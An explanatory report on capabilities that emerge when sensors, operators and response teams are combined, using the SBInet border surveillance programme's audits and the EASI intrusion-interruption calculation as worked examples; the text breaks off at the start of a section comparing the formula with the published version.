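# Capabilities that arise from combining agents, sensors and human operators: how to specify, model and test them

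## What it means for a capability to belong to a combination

Machines and people can often do together what none of them could do alone. For example, a hypothetical site might have three lines of sensors around a building, an operator who watches the alarms on a screen, and a response team in a hut by the gate. Without the team, the sensors would only record the time and place of an intrusion, perhaps with some video. The team needs the sensors to know that there is an intruder and where to go. The operator could do little alone beyond watching from a window. Together, with working links between them, they can stop an intruder.

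Such combinations include border surveillance and air defence systems, robot teams, drone swarms and, more recently, teams of AI agents. The people who buy or approve them have figures for each part but no datasheet for the whole.

A *capability* is the ability to bring about a stated outcome under stated conditions. "A guard reaches anyone who climbs the fence before that person gets to the building, at night and in rain" comes much closer to describing one than "securing the area", which states neither an outcome nor conditions. A *constituent system* is a machine, software agent, person or team that works on its own and also takes part in a larger whole. The *composed system* consists of the constituent systems, the people and the links between them. An *operator* is a person who supervises, directs or interprets the machines while the system is in use, such as the person at the site who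 decides whether a burglar or a fox set off an alarm. An *emergent capability* is one that the composed system has but none of its constituent systems has alone.

### Systems of systems

Engineers call a composed system a *system of systems* when its parts have separate owners and managers. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces an international standard's definition centred on emergent capability, in which the systems interact to provide something that none of them can accomplish alone. Nearly any system would meet that criterion by itself. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, had already complained that a personal computer would qualify under the usual meaning of "system of systems", since its disk drive, monitor and processor are also systems.

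To fix this, he proposed two tests. The first is operational independence, which means that each piece can still do useful work for somebody when separated from the whole. The second is managerial independence, which means that the pieces actually do operate independently, with their own buyers and purposes, even while they belong to the whole. A single missile fails because its motor and body do not operate independently. An air defence network passes if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate on their own. Such networks have fallback modes, the most basic of which is a gunner with binoculars.

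Later writers usually credit Maier with five characteristics. Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, spelled them out:

- *Operational independence.* Each constituent system is useful by itself.
- *Managerial independence.* Each has its own management and goes on serving its own purposes.
- *Geographic distribution.* The parts often lie far apart, and they exchange information rather than matter or energy.
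- *Emergent behaviour.* The whole performs functions that reside in none of the parts.
- *Evolutionary development.* The whole is never finished; people add, remove and change functions as they gain experience with it.

*Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) gives an example that has all five. Several city councils in one metropolitan area own drones, and each council flies its drones on its own missions and buys or retires them when it likes. When a flood threatens, the drones fly to the danger zone as a flock, then split into smaller flocks that each watch a smaller area. No single drone could do this.

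Sources differ on how many of the five characteristics a system must have. Cavalcante and colleagues require all of them, while Sage and Cuppan require all or a majority. In his own 1998 paper, Maier bases the definition on the two kinds of independence and explicitly argues against using distance. He wrote that air defences on one warship and air defences spread over hundreds of square miles pose the same basic design problem if a single authority buys and commands them. Distance only limits the kinds of link the designer can use.

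In *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems*, Soyez, Morvan and colleagues (2026) model a fleet of autonomous vehicles at a container port, where two vehicles can couple to carry a forty-foot container that neither could carry alone. Their definition of a system of systems requires its constituent systems to be geographically distributed, so the two vehicles stop counting as constituent systems while they are coupled. They handle this with a special category for parts that temporarily break the rules. It seems simpler to drop geographic distribution from the definition.

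Whether the guarded site is a system of systems depends largely on who employs the guards. If one security firm bought the sensors and pays both the operator and the team, Maier would call it an ordinary system. If the response comes from the local police, who have a separate budget and other calls to answer, the site starts to look like a system of systems. The capability is emergent in both cases, but the police can change their shifts or radios without asking the site's owner, and last year's evidence about response times may then be of little use.

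Systems of systems are also classified by how they are controlled. Maier defined three types, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth, "acknowledged", after finding that US defence systems resembled two of his types without fitting either.

| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central authority manages the whole for a set purpose, and the parts normally work to its orders | An air defence network |
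| Acknowledged | The whole has its own manager, goals and funding, but each part keeps its own management and funding too | US defence programmes that join separately managed systems |
| Collaborative | The owners of the parts cooperate more or less voluntarily towards an agreed purpose, and no central body can compel them | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is neither a central management nor an agreed purpose | A national economy |

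Real cases mix the types and change from one to another. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency. *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems* (Honour, 2013) describes the Global Earth Observation System of Systems, which pools data from many countries' observing systems. A consortium of twelve members guides it while respecting each system's own charter, so it could be called acknowledged or collaborative.

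Getting the type wrong causes practical problems. The manager of a directed system can, up to a point, order a part to act against its owner's interest. Maier warned that if the builders of a collaborative system assume they have that power, cooperation will fail at the administrative boundaries. He gave the International Space Station as a troubled case between the two types. The station needed a Russian component to stay in orbit, but the organisation in charge of development had limited influence over whether the Russian space agency delivered it on time, or at all.

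### What engineers mean by emergence

Engineers mostly use "emergent" to say that a property belongs to a whole rather than to its parts. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, in *Emergence*, start from the systems theorist Checkland's principle that some properties are "meaningful only when attributed to the whole". Their examples are ammonia, which smells although hydrogen and nitrogen do not, and a bird, which can fly although a wing alone cannot. *Distributed Real Time Cyber Physical Systems* (2018), a set of University of Florence course slides, gives a stricter definition, in which a phenomenon of the whole is emergent if and only if it is new compared with what each part exhibits apart from its relations to the others. A fence sensor considered apart from its relations to other parts has a range and a false-alarm rate, but it does not have the ability to intercept, and no improvement to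 the sensor will give it that ability.

Interception is a capability of the whole system, but it follows from the parts and the way they interact. Someone who knows how often the sensors detect an intruder, how long the operator takes to handle an alarm, how far the team has to run and how long the intruder needs can work out how often the team will arrive in time. Where the interactions are too complex for arithmetic, as with forty drones that all steer in response to one another, a simulation can show the resulting behaviour.

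Philosophers have often used "emergent" in a stronger sense. Adcock and colleagues quote a definition from *The Oxford Companion to Philosophy* in which an emergent property arises out of simpler constituents but is "neither predictable from, nor reducible to" their characteristics. Consciousness is the usual candidate. Abbott, whom they also cite, disputes that anything fits this definition, because he holds that higher-level entities always reduce to physical forces. Engineers don't have to settle that argument, but in practice they have to assume that a capability can be derived from the parts of the system. If nobody could derive a site's ability to intercept intruders from its sensors, people and links, no calculation or simulation could help predict it, and the only way to measure it would be to run the site and count the interceptions.

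In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby attributes much of the apparent mystery of emergence to gaps in people's models. He notes that traffic jams look emergent until someone adds the right details to the model of behaviour at the level below. He also argues that being able to derive a property from the parts does not mean we should always do so. Physicists have a molecular theory of gases but still use Boyle's law. Similarly, measuring the capability of a guarded site as a whole will sometimes be better than computing it from the parts.

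Engineers disagree about whether emergent behaviour has to be unexpected. Cavalcante and colleagues say it is unexpected "by definition", because an observer who knew every drone in a flock individually still could not deduce how the flock would behave. They acknowledge that this is awkward, since the flock's designers must then plan for behaviour that is both expected and unexpected. Adcock and colleagues report that some practitioners use the word only for surprises and call everything else synergy or system-level behaviour. But the same article also describes Page's category of "simple" emergence, which designers can predict. For example, controlled flight needs wings, propulsion and a control system, properly connected. No single part provides it, yet it surprises no one. Sage and Cuppan expect emergent behaviour to fulfil the main purposes for which people build systems of systems. It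 would be odd to rely on such behaviour if no one could foresee it. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, still list predictability among the open controversies.

It is better to let "emergent" mean only that no constituent system has the capability alone, and to treat surprise separately. The flock argument is weaker than it seems, because studying drones one at a time leaves out their interactions. A simulation of thirty drones that all follow the same steering rule can show the flock before anyone flies it. Surprise also depends on the observer and wears off. If emergence required surprise, a capability that astonished its builders in the first trial would stop being emergent by the second, even though the system had not changed.

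Adcock and colleagues consider systems of systems especially prone to surprises because their parts were designed to operate independently. They cite the North American blackout of 2003, when a shutdown cascaded through the power grid. They follow Page in calling such cases "strong" emergence, as opposed to "weak" emergence, which designers expect and want. Rushby instead uses "weak" for emergence that reflects the weakness of current theories, so the two labels are more confusing than useful.

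### Adding up, redundancy and complementarity

Combining components can improve results through addition, redundancy or complementarity. People easily confuse the three, but only complementarity creates a capability that was not there before. Two delivery robots carrying twice as many parcels as one is an example of addition. A second sensor on the same stretch of fence provides redundancy because it covers for the first when it breaks. Two robots are complementary when together they shift a crate that neither could move alone.

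Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey of the field, offer definitions precise enough to keep the cases apart:

- *Cooperation*: two or more robots intend to contribute to a shared goal or a set of related tasks, and have no adversarial intent towards one another.
- *Coordination*: cooperating robots exchange information to plan their actions or decisions, so as to carry out interdependent tasks more effectively than one robot could.
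- *Capability complementarity*: cooperating robots use their joint capabilities for tasks "unattainable by any individual robot alone".
- *Collaboration*: cooperation, coordination and capability complementarity together.

One illustration is a warehouse of identical robots, where moving a small box takes one robot, a medium box two and a large box three. Robots that each pick a small box at random are cooperating, though inefficiently, because two may head for the same box. If they broadcast their choices, they are coordinating and move the small boxes faster, but a single robot could still move any of those boxes. Complementarity begins with the medium box, which no robot can move alone. It requires neither different kinds of robot nor a plan. Two robots that happen to arrive at the same medium box and move it together show complementarity without coordination.

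Let F(S) be 1 if a set of parts S can bring about the outcome under the stated conditions, and 0 if it cannot. Complementarity requires F(S) = 1 for the team and F({i}) = 0 for every member i taken alone. This establishes that no single member is enough, but not that the team needs every member. If an idle third robot joins the pair with the medium box, the condition still holds, because the three succeed together and none of them succeeds alone. Finding out which parts the team needs requires removing parts and testing whether the rest can still bring about the outcome.

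Deadlines make it harder to tell whether a capability belongs to a combination. Suppose a depot has to deliver a hundred parcels by noon and one robot can manage only fifty. Two robots can meet the deadline, so the formula is satisfied. Karam and colleagues also require a combined capability that makes the outcome attainable, and two robots doing the same job side by side have none. This extra requirement is worth keeping, even though only the pair can deliver a hundred parcels by noon, because without it any amount of work becomes an emergent capability once someone sets the quota high enough. The guarded site also has a deadline, but it easily meets the requirement because the sensors provide the place and time, the operator provides the judgment, and the team goes there.

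Whether a part is redundant also depends on how the task is worded. Suppose two sensors cover the same stretch of fence and either would detect a climber. For the task "detect a climber", the second sensor adds reliability but no new capability. If the task is "detect a climber even if any one sensor has failed", the pair can meet it but neither sensor can alone. Karam and colleagues accept that redundant parts may become complementary when the task demands success under failures that no individual can survive alone. Deciding whether a combination has an emergent capability therefore requires specifying the outcome and the conditions first.

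The survey's definitions cover only robots. When a person supervises a swarm, Karam and colleagues apply the test to the robots' combined capabilities and treat the human's contribution as directing them. These definitions are too narrow for the guarded site, where the operator's judgment is one of the combined abilities. The test works just as well when some of the parts are people.

### How interaction creates a capability

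Complementary parts produce no joint capability until they interact. They do so in four main ways, of which *passing information* is the most familiar. In one system that Karam and colleagues describe, robots exchange maps of what each has observed and the confidence of those observations. This extends the team's perception beyond any member's sensing range and steers the robots towards the places they have covered least. Information can also pass without a message, when one party changes the shared environment and another observes the change. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, call this a stigmergic flow. Their example is drivers on a busy highway, who use indicators and horns but rely heavily on watching how the other cars move. Designers easily overlook such flows.

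The order of actions can matter as much as the actions themselves. At the site, the same sensors, operator and team intercept the intruder if the alarm comes while the intruder still has a wall to climb, but achieve nothing useful if it comes when the intruder is on the way out.

Parts can also *cover different places or conditions*. Karam and colleagues discuss a search-and-rescue scenario in which a human-controlled aerial robot is better at judging whether a victim is present, while ground robots can approach the victim and enter areas the aerial robot cannot reach. Neither kind of robot could both find and retrieve a victim. Similarly, a camera can cover a fence in daylight and a thermal sensor can cover it in darkness.

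The last way is *acting jointly*, with several parts working on the same object at the same time. The coupled port vehicles do this, as do the small e-puck robots in another study from the survey, which push objects too heavy for any one of them. Each robot uses the object's movement to guide its own pushing. Most real combinations combine several of these four ways. The guarded site, for example, depends on information, order and coverage, but not on joint action.

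Establishing such a capability takes several steps, in roughly this order. The first are to state the outcome and the conditions, calculate from the parts how often the whole should succeed, and allow for what the operator can handle. Simulation then adds the interactions that the calculation leaves out, and field trials test the assembled system. The last steps are to show that the combination, rather than any single part, produces the result, and to decide how far and for how long anyone should rely on it.

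## Stating the capability as an outcome that can be tested

No test can show that a site fails to "secure the area", because the phrase does not define failure. The owner of the guarded site can fix this by answering six questions:

- *Which area?* The ground between the fence and the building.
- *Against whom?* One adult on foot, with hand tools and no help from inside.
- *In what conditions?* At any hour, in rain, and in wind of up to 40 kilometres an hour.
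- *With how many staff?* One operator and a response team of two.
- *Within what time?* Before the intruder reaches the building.
- *How often?* In at least 80% of attempts.

Together the answers state that, under those conditions and with those staff, the guards stop at least four in five lone intruders before they reach the building. The owner could test whether this is true by paying people to climb the fence on different nights and counting how many reach the building. The number of climbs needed depends on how sure the owner wants to be.

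The claim does not cover two intruders, a van driven through the gate, or snow. The owner knows about those gaps and may accept them. If nobody states the conditions, a supplier can run the test on a dry afternoon with five guards and report a success. Someone also has to judge whether an 80% rate, which lets one intruder in five through, is tolerable given what a better rate would cost.

The statement also needs a limit on wasted call-outs, say two a night. Without one, the guards could catch more intruders by responding to every alarm, even those set off by foxes, but they would eventually be too tired to keep doing so.

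### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A *measure of performance*, such as a sensor's detection rate, describes how well one part does its job, while a *measure of effectiveness* describes how often the whole system achieves the outcome. Suppliers usually quote measures of performance, and buyers tend to assume that if those are good, the system's effectiveness will be too.

Good figures for each component don't guarantee that the system will stop intruders. Suppose the fence sensors detect 99% of climbers, the operator recognises 98% of real intruders and takes one minute to do so, and the response team always reaches the building four minutes after the operator's call. If an intruder needs only three minutes to get from the fence to the building, the team always arrives two minutes late and stops nobody. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% wouldn't help, but moving the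 team's hut closer to the building might help a lot.

Intruders also react to the system. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) describes a 2020 RAND study which found that, in certain locations, surveillance towers on the US border made it harder for agents to catch people, because crossers went out of their way to avoid the towers. A tower's detection rate covers only the people who come within its range, so it can stay high even when agents are less able to catch people crossing.

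Measures of performance are still useful. They are easier to collect, they help engineers find the weak part, and any calculation of the outcome starts from them.

### The mission thread

A *mission thread* connects the two kinds of measure. It is the ordered chain of actions from the first signal to the outcome, together with the part responsible for each action. Current US guidance on the method is in the Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023), now in its second version, and the department has since added a *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025) for engineers who build the models. US practice uses two terms. In slides by Bestard (2023), a "mission thread" lists only the tasks, and a "mission engineering thread" adds the entity that carries out each one. This report uses "mission thread" for the version with both, which is more useful here.

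For the guarded site, the thread might look like this:

| Step | Action | Part responsible | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register someone climbing the fence | Outer line of sensors | Share of climbers detected |
| 2 | Carry the alarm and its location to the screen | Data link | Delay, and share of alarms lost |
| 3 | Decide whether a person set off the alarm | Operator | Time taken, and share of correct decisions |
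| 4 | Tell the team where to go | Operator and radio | Time taken, and share of messages understood |
| 5 | Run to the intruder | Response team | Travel time |
| 6 | Stop the intruder before the building | Response team | Share of attempts stopped |

The first five rows contain measures of performance. The last contains the measure of effectiveness, which depends on all the others. The intruder also has a thread (climbing the fence, crossing the ground and reaching the building), and the guards have to finish theirs first.

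Writing out the thread tends to reveal steps that nobody is responsible for. For example, the intruder keeps moving between steps 4 and 6, so the team is running towards a place the intruder has already left. Somebody has to follow the intruder on the inner sensors or a camera, and radio the new position to the team. If the operator has to do this, they cannot judge the next alarm at the same time.

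In the method that slides from INCOSE summarise, engineers define the outcome measures before they write any threads. They then write one thread for the current arrangement and others for the alternatives, and compare how each affects the outcome measures. At the site, one alternative might be to move the hut and another to buy better sensors. In the presentation *Connecting Mission Engineering, System of Systems, Systems Engineering and Test & Evaluation*, Defense Department engineer Pratley (2023) calls it critical to break missions down into "actionable and testable" threads.

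### SBInet: what the programme promised

SBInet was in effect an attempt to build a guarded site hundreds of miles long. The US Department of Homeland Security launched its Secure Border Initiative in November 2005. In September 2006 Customs and Border Protection, the agency that includes the Border Patrol, hired Boeing to build the technology. Most of the public evidence about what followed comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

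GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (May 2010) describes the plan to help the agency detect, identify, classify, track and respond to illegal crossings. Ground sensors would pick up footsteps and vehicles, and radar on towers would pick up movement. Operators would then use tower cameras to see what was moving. Software would combine this information into a "common operating picture" on screens in command centres and agents' vehicles. It would also relate each crossing to the positions of nearby agents, so that they could decide how to respond.

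This mission thread runs from a footstep to an arrest. In November 2008 the programme office settled on three "key performance parameters", the main numerical targets the system had to meet to count as successful: the probability of detecting an item of interest, the probability of identifying it correctly, and the share of time the system was available. None of them measured what happened after identification, including whether anyone was arrested. The office lowered all three targets at the same time, and other parts of the plan shrank over the following year.

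| | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting items of interest | 95% | 70% |
| Identifying them correctly | 95% | 70% |
| Availability | 95% | 85% |
| Requirements on components | 1,286 | 880 |
| Length of border in the first phase | 655 miles | 387 miles |

GAO multiplied the new targets for detection and identification. A system that detected 70% of the items that crossed and identified 70% of those would identify 49% of all the items, compared with about 90% under the old targets. If the permitted downtime occurred at random, the figure would drop to about 42%.

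Even a system that scored 95% on all three parameters might not have contributed to a single arrest, because none of them measured how often an agent reached the person crossing. The department had also not identified the benefits it expected from the first phase. Officials told the auditors that doing so would be premature because they did not yet know what role the system would play in controlling the border. The programme's director gave a similar reason for the lower targets, saying that officials had a limited understanding of what they needed when they set the original ones. That is a fair reason to revise a target, but it also means that the department was buying components before it had decided what the system was for.

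### How the requirements came apart

On paper, the programme office turned the 69 operational requirements for the first two sites into 97 system requirements, and those into 1,286 component requirements. But in 2008 GAO checked a random sample of component requirements and found that a large percentage could not be traced to any higher-level requirement. A separate departmental review found that some of the operational requirements were unaffordable and unverifiable.

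The programme cut the requirements from 1,286 to 880 for several reasons, some of them sensible. It dropped 281 requirements on communications and network equipment, many because it chose to use an existing government network instead of having Boeing develop one. GAO gave it credit for that decision. Officials also said that some requirements were duplicates or poorly written. The programme removed the other 125 through waivers and deviations, which allow a contractor to deliver something that does not meet the specification.

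Some of these exemptions moved work within the thread, from the ground sensors and radar to the operators and their cameras. The specification required ground sensors that could distinguish people, vehicles and animals, but those bought for the first sites could not tell a person from an animal. The radar was also supposed to classify its targets and could not.

The cameras were supposed to be usable out to 10 kilometres, but in an early trial users judged the daytime cameras ineffective for identifying people beyond 5. The radar reached 10 kilometres instead of the required 20. These figures imply that between 5 and 10 kilometres the radar could show that something was moving, but an operator could not use the daytime camera to tell whether it was a person. Each shortfall looks like a problem with one component, so this gap becomes apparent only when someone compares the two ranges.

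### How the tests were written and run

An earlier report with the same main title, GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (January 2010), examined the testing. The overall plan was sound, moving from tests of individual components to tests of the integrated system, then to acceptance at the deployment site, and finally to operational tests with the Border Patrol and an independent Army team. Boeing planned and ran the component and system tests, while government staff reviewed the plans and observed.

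One component's plan matched 28 of its 100 requirements to the wrong test cases. From a sample, the auditors estimated that 97% of component test cases listed the steps to follow, but only 37% fully described the test environment and 32% gave the necessary inputs. Without those details, it is hard to repeat a test or work out why it failed.

Testers then departed from the approved procedure in 72% of the test cases they ran, including all 12 for the system as a whole. Some changes were trivial, such as correcting the colour of an indicator light, but others replaced whole procedures. In one case testers crossed out a step confirming that sensor detections had arrived, and wrote by hand that they had not tested those sensors. In another, according to an independent contractor, they limited a radar scan to a small predetermined area and period, ignored everything else and recorded a pass.

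The programme office complained to Boeing in April 2009 that changes to the system tests seemed "designed to pass the test instead of designed to qualify the system". Customs and Border Protection later agreed that there were too many changes, but said that those to the system tests were largely procedural and did not affect what the tests verified. This is plausible for some of the changes, but it does not explain the change to the radar test, which was a component test. That change reduced the area scanned, and a radar that works on one small patch may not work across its sector, so the test no longer checked the same claim.

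Officials blamed a tight schedule, skipped rehearsals and ambiguous requirements. Because of the ambiguity, testers interpreted requirements differently from the people who had written the procedure, and rewrote steps to fit their own interpretation. If a requirement has no agreed meaning before the test, testers end up choosing one, often under pressure to finish.

Testing did find real faults. Between March 2008 and July 2009 the programme recorded 1,333 defects, and new ones generally appeared faster than engineers fixed the old ones. About 60% had no assigned priority, so it was hard to know how serious the backlog was. Five of the defects were bad enough to delay installation:

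- A radar circuit breaker kept tripping.
- Workstations crashed.
- Towers swayed too much in bad weather.
- The radar produced false detections in bad weather.
- Camera images were blurred.

Border Patrol operators tried the system for a week in spring 2009, in good weather, and compared it with an earlier prototype and with truck-mounted radar and cameras. They found that the new cameras had half the range of those on the trucks, and they doubted the radar's accuracy. But they considered the common operating picture a significant improvement on both older systems. Programme officials attributed some of the complaints to the operators' unfamiliarity with the new system. The Border Patrol replied that the operators had experience with the older equipment and had received two days of training on the new system.

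### What SBInet delivered and why it ended

The Secretary of Homeland Security ended SBInet as originally conceived in January 2011 because it did not meet standards of cost-effectiveness and viability. By then the programme had built 15 sensor towers and 10 communication towers in Arizona, covering 53 miles of border. *Border Security* (Stana, 2011), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that about $1.5 billion had been allocated to SBInet and that the order for the Arizona deployment was worth about $164 million. Running the towers would cost up to $18 million a year.

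The towers stayed in use. Border Patrol officials said they now had continuous surveillance in areas that previously had none. Operators could check whether a ground sensor had picked up a real threat. Agents could choose where to intercept a group, and they were safer because they knew what they were approaching. A shift commander in Tucson called the system considerably better than what the sector had before. In one week of January 2011, the system was available over 96% of the time, against a requirement of 85%, although the contractor's manager said firm conclusions would take a year of data. The towers still had blind spots behind terrain and worked poorly in bad weather.

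These benefits are evidence that the combination was useful, because choosing where to intercept people requires a sensor, an operator and an agent to work together. But they come mostly from users' accounts and do not include a success rate. The delivered system also lacked some of the planned links between seeing and responding. Displaying agents' positions and sending the picture to laptops in their vehicles had proved difficult and costly, so the programme dropped both.

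The evidence behind the decision to stop was also incomplete. An independent Army command was testing how well the system worked in the field, but it gave its first briefing in March 2011, two months after the announcement. The department had a study comparing fixed towers, mobile units, hand-held equipment and drones. The first phase was limited to six weeks, and the study did not consider combinations of those technologies in the same area. It therefore provided little evidence about which mix would work best, although the department planned to buy a mix next.

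### The successor towers

The replacement plan for Arizona relied on several separate purchases. The most expensive was a new set of radar and camera towers called Integrated Fixed Towers. Because the towers were to be bought more or less ready-made, Customs and Border Protection planned only a 30-day "limited user test" at one site, Nogales, before deploying towers to 50 locations.

Such a test could show how agents used the towers and what the towers added to their work at Nogales in that month. As GAO's *Arizona Border Surveillance Technology Plan* (2014) pointed out, it could not show how the towers would perform on other terrain or in other weather. The department's director of testing had said that a clear, warm day without much wind would not represent days with rain, snow or lightning. The Army's tests of SBInet had already found that rugged ground and weather degraded the radar,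 yet the new test left out such conditions. The department nevertheless rejected GAO's recommendation to revise the plan.

Buying ready-made equipment can justify testing the equipment less, but it doesn't justify testing the capability less, because the capability also depends on the terrain, the operators and the agents' driving times.

Records of actual arrests did not show how much the towers helped. The Border Patrol's database had a field for recording whether a camera, a sensor, a dog team or some other asset had helped. Across the Tucson sector, from October 2009 to June 2013, agents left it empty in 69% of 166,976 apprehension events. An empty field could mean that no asset had helped or that nobody had filled it in. About 43% of the events took place within range of a tower, but that does not show that the towers contributed to them. Towers may also have contributed to arrests outside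 their range, because agents sometimes let a group move inland to a better place to stop it.

The agency made the field compulsory in June 2014. *Southwest Border* (Gambler, 2017) reports that by 2017 the agency had produced one case study of what surveillance technology contributed, limited to a single location and selected technologies. The agency had deployed 15 of 53 planned towers and also planned to replace the original 15 from SBInet.

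Even a complete record of assists would count only successes. Measuring effectiveness also requires the number of attempts, including those that nobody noticed. A testable statement for the border might be that, on a given stretch at night, a given number of agents on shift stop at least 70% of groups on foot before the first paved road. The Border Patrol cannot directly count groups that no one saw, but it could send role-players across and count those.

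The latest official reports suggest that the main targets still describe the equipment. In 2022 the department merged four kinds of tower, including the Integrated Fixed Towers, into one programme. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) counts 803 towers in the field and a plan for about 2,300 by 2034. The programme has three key performance parameters, for detection, availability and data transmission. As with SBInet, none covers the response. The existing towers meet all three parameters, and testing for future deployments has not begun. At the end of September 2025, more than three years after it started, the programme had no approved baseline for its cost, schedule and performance.

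A 2025 law requires the towers it funds to detect, identify, classify and track items of interest autonomously, according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. A tower can meet this requirement on a stretch of border where no agent is close enough to respond.

Arrest counts can be a misleading measure of how effective border security is. *Northern Border Security* (MacLeod, 2026), GAO testimony from June, reports that apprehensions at the Canadian border rose from 6,618 in fiscal year 2019 to 24,968 in 2024, while the number of agents fell by about 6%. Officials attributed part of the rise to more people trying to cross after flying to Canada. In the Swanton sector, where apprehensions rose most, drug seizures fell from 165 to 39. Officials there said that agents were spending more time processing migrants and could not target as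 many shipments.

GAO recommended in 2019 that the Border Patrol develop measures of its effectiveness on that border. As of April 2026, officials were still working on them and expected to introduce them from fiscal year 2027. Between 2019 and 2024, the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors, but at the end of that period it had filled only 88 of the 115 posts for specialists whose duties include watching the feeds.

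## Calculating the capability from its parts

None of the main targets for the border towers covered the response. In the 1970s, Harold Bennett of Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, devised a method that does include it, called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, for judging security at nuclear facilities (Bennett, 1977, *EASI*). It combines detection, assessment of the alarm, communication, delay and response time into a *probability of interruption*, the chance that a response reaches an intruder before the intruder finishes. The calculation is short enough for a programmable pocket calculator. Bennett warned that the method's usefulness depends on whether the analyst picks the right intrusion plans to study and has realistic data for them.

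### Timely detection

Sandia National Laboratories' training course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) explains why two simpler ways to score a site are not enough. The first adds up how long the fences, walls and doors delay an intruder and compares the total with the guards' response time, but a wall that takes ten minutes to get through is little use if nobody knows the intruder is there. The second calculates the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder, which can be high even when the alarm is on the last door and the guards are five minutes away, too far to arrive in time.

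A site needs *timely detection*, which means detecting the intruder while the response still has time to arrive. In the course's method, the analyst starts at the target and adds up the delays backwards along the intruder's path until the total exceeds the response time. The last sensor before that point is the *critical detection point*. The probability of interruption is the chance that this sensor or an earlier one detects the intruder, so later sensors are not counted.

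In one of the course's examples, the guards need 120 seconds to respond, and only the first two sensors on the path detect intruders early enough. Those sensors detect 10% and 60% of intruders, so the probability of interruption is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64. The next three sensors detect 70%, 90% and 100%, but too late for the guards to respond in time. The course then cuts the response time to 40 seconds, adds 30 seconds of delay at the target and improves the second sensor to 90%. The probability rises to 0.997, largely because the third and fourth sensors now leave the guards enough time.

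The rule treats the response time as a fixed number, although guards are sometimes slow to find their boots. EASI lets the times vary.

### The formula

EASI follows the intruder along one path and needs three numbers for each line of sensors.

*The chance of an alarm.* Let d_i be the chance that line i detects the intruder, and c the chance that the operator handles the alarm correctly, by recognising it as real and telling the team where to go. The chance that line i alerts the team is

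a_i = d_i × c

*The chance that the team is in time.* This is the chance that the response takes less time than the intruder still needs. If response times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is

r_i = Φ((time left − mean response time) / standard deviation)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean. If the time left equals the mean response time, x is 0 and the team has a 50% chance of arriving in time. If the time left is two standard deviations shorter than the mean, the chance drops to about 2%.

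One part of the calculation is the chance that no earlier line has already alerted the team. The team sets off at the first alarm that the operator handles correctly, so line 2 matters only if line 1 produced no such alarm, which has probability 1 − a_1. Line 3 matters only if both earlier lines failed.

The analyst multiplies the three numbers for each line and adds up the results. With three lines, the probability of interruption is

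P = a_1 r_1 + (1 − a_1) a_2 r_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) a_3 r_3

### The guarded site's numbers

Suppose an intruder at the guarded site needs seven minutes to get from the outer fence to the building, because a second fence and a wall are in the way. The three lines of sensors detect 50%, 80% and 90% of intruders, and the operator handles 90% of real alarms correctly. The response takes 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 90 seconds, and the operator uses 60 of the 300 seconds.

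| Line | Detection | Chance of an alarm (a) | Time left | Chance the team is in time (r) | Chance of no earlier alarm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.5 | 0.45 | 420 s | 0.91 | 1 | 0.409 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.72 | 300 s | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.198 |
| Inner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 120 s | 0.02 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **0.61** |

The sensors together detect 99% of intruders, and the operator alerts the team to 97%. But the team reaches only 61% in time, well short of the 80% the owner asked for.

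Changing one input at a time shows where the 61% comes from.

| Change | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| No sensors, no operator or no response team | 0 |
| No outer sensors | 0.37 |
| No middle sensors | 0.42 |
| No inner sensors | 0.61 |
| Response one minute faster | 0.75 |
| Response one minute slower | 0.44 |
| Outer and inner detection rates swapped | 0.81 |

Interception counts as an emergent capability because of the zeros in the table. The other rows do not show a fixed contribution from each part, because how much the site loses without one line of sensors depends on which other lines it has.

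The inner sensors are the most sensitive on the site but contribute almost nothing, because they leave the team two minutes for a job that takes five. Replacing them with perfect sensors would still leave the total at 0.61. The outer sensors miss half of all intruders but contribute two-thirds of the interruptions.

Swapping the two detection rates would bring the site just above the owner's target. This would take more than moving the equipment, because a sensor that detects 90% of people beside a sheltered wall may do much worse on a windy fence. Still, the owner knows that money for better sensors should go to the outer fence.

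A faster response helps at every line. Saving one minute raises the chance of arriving in time from 0.91 to 0.98 after an outer alarm, and from 0.50 to 0.75 after a middle one. The formula gives the same result whether the operator or the team saves that minute.

The operator is essential at the site as built, because alarms go only to the operator's screen. If the owner instead connected the sensors directly to the team's hut, and the team ran to every alarm, the site would avoid the operator's one-minute delay and the 10% of alarms that the operator mishandles. The probability of interruption would rise to about 0.80, so by this calculation the site would be better off without an operator. But the formula has no term for false alarms, which are the main reason for having an operator, so the owner's limit of two wasted call-outs a night needs a separate check. The formula also uses the same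 one-minute delay and 90% success rate however many alarms come in, which is unlikely to hold on a busy night.

### Differences from the published formula

The appendix to *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) contains the full mathematics. It uses the same sum over lines as above, but three details differ.

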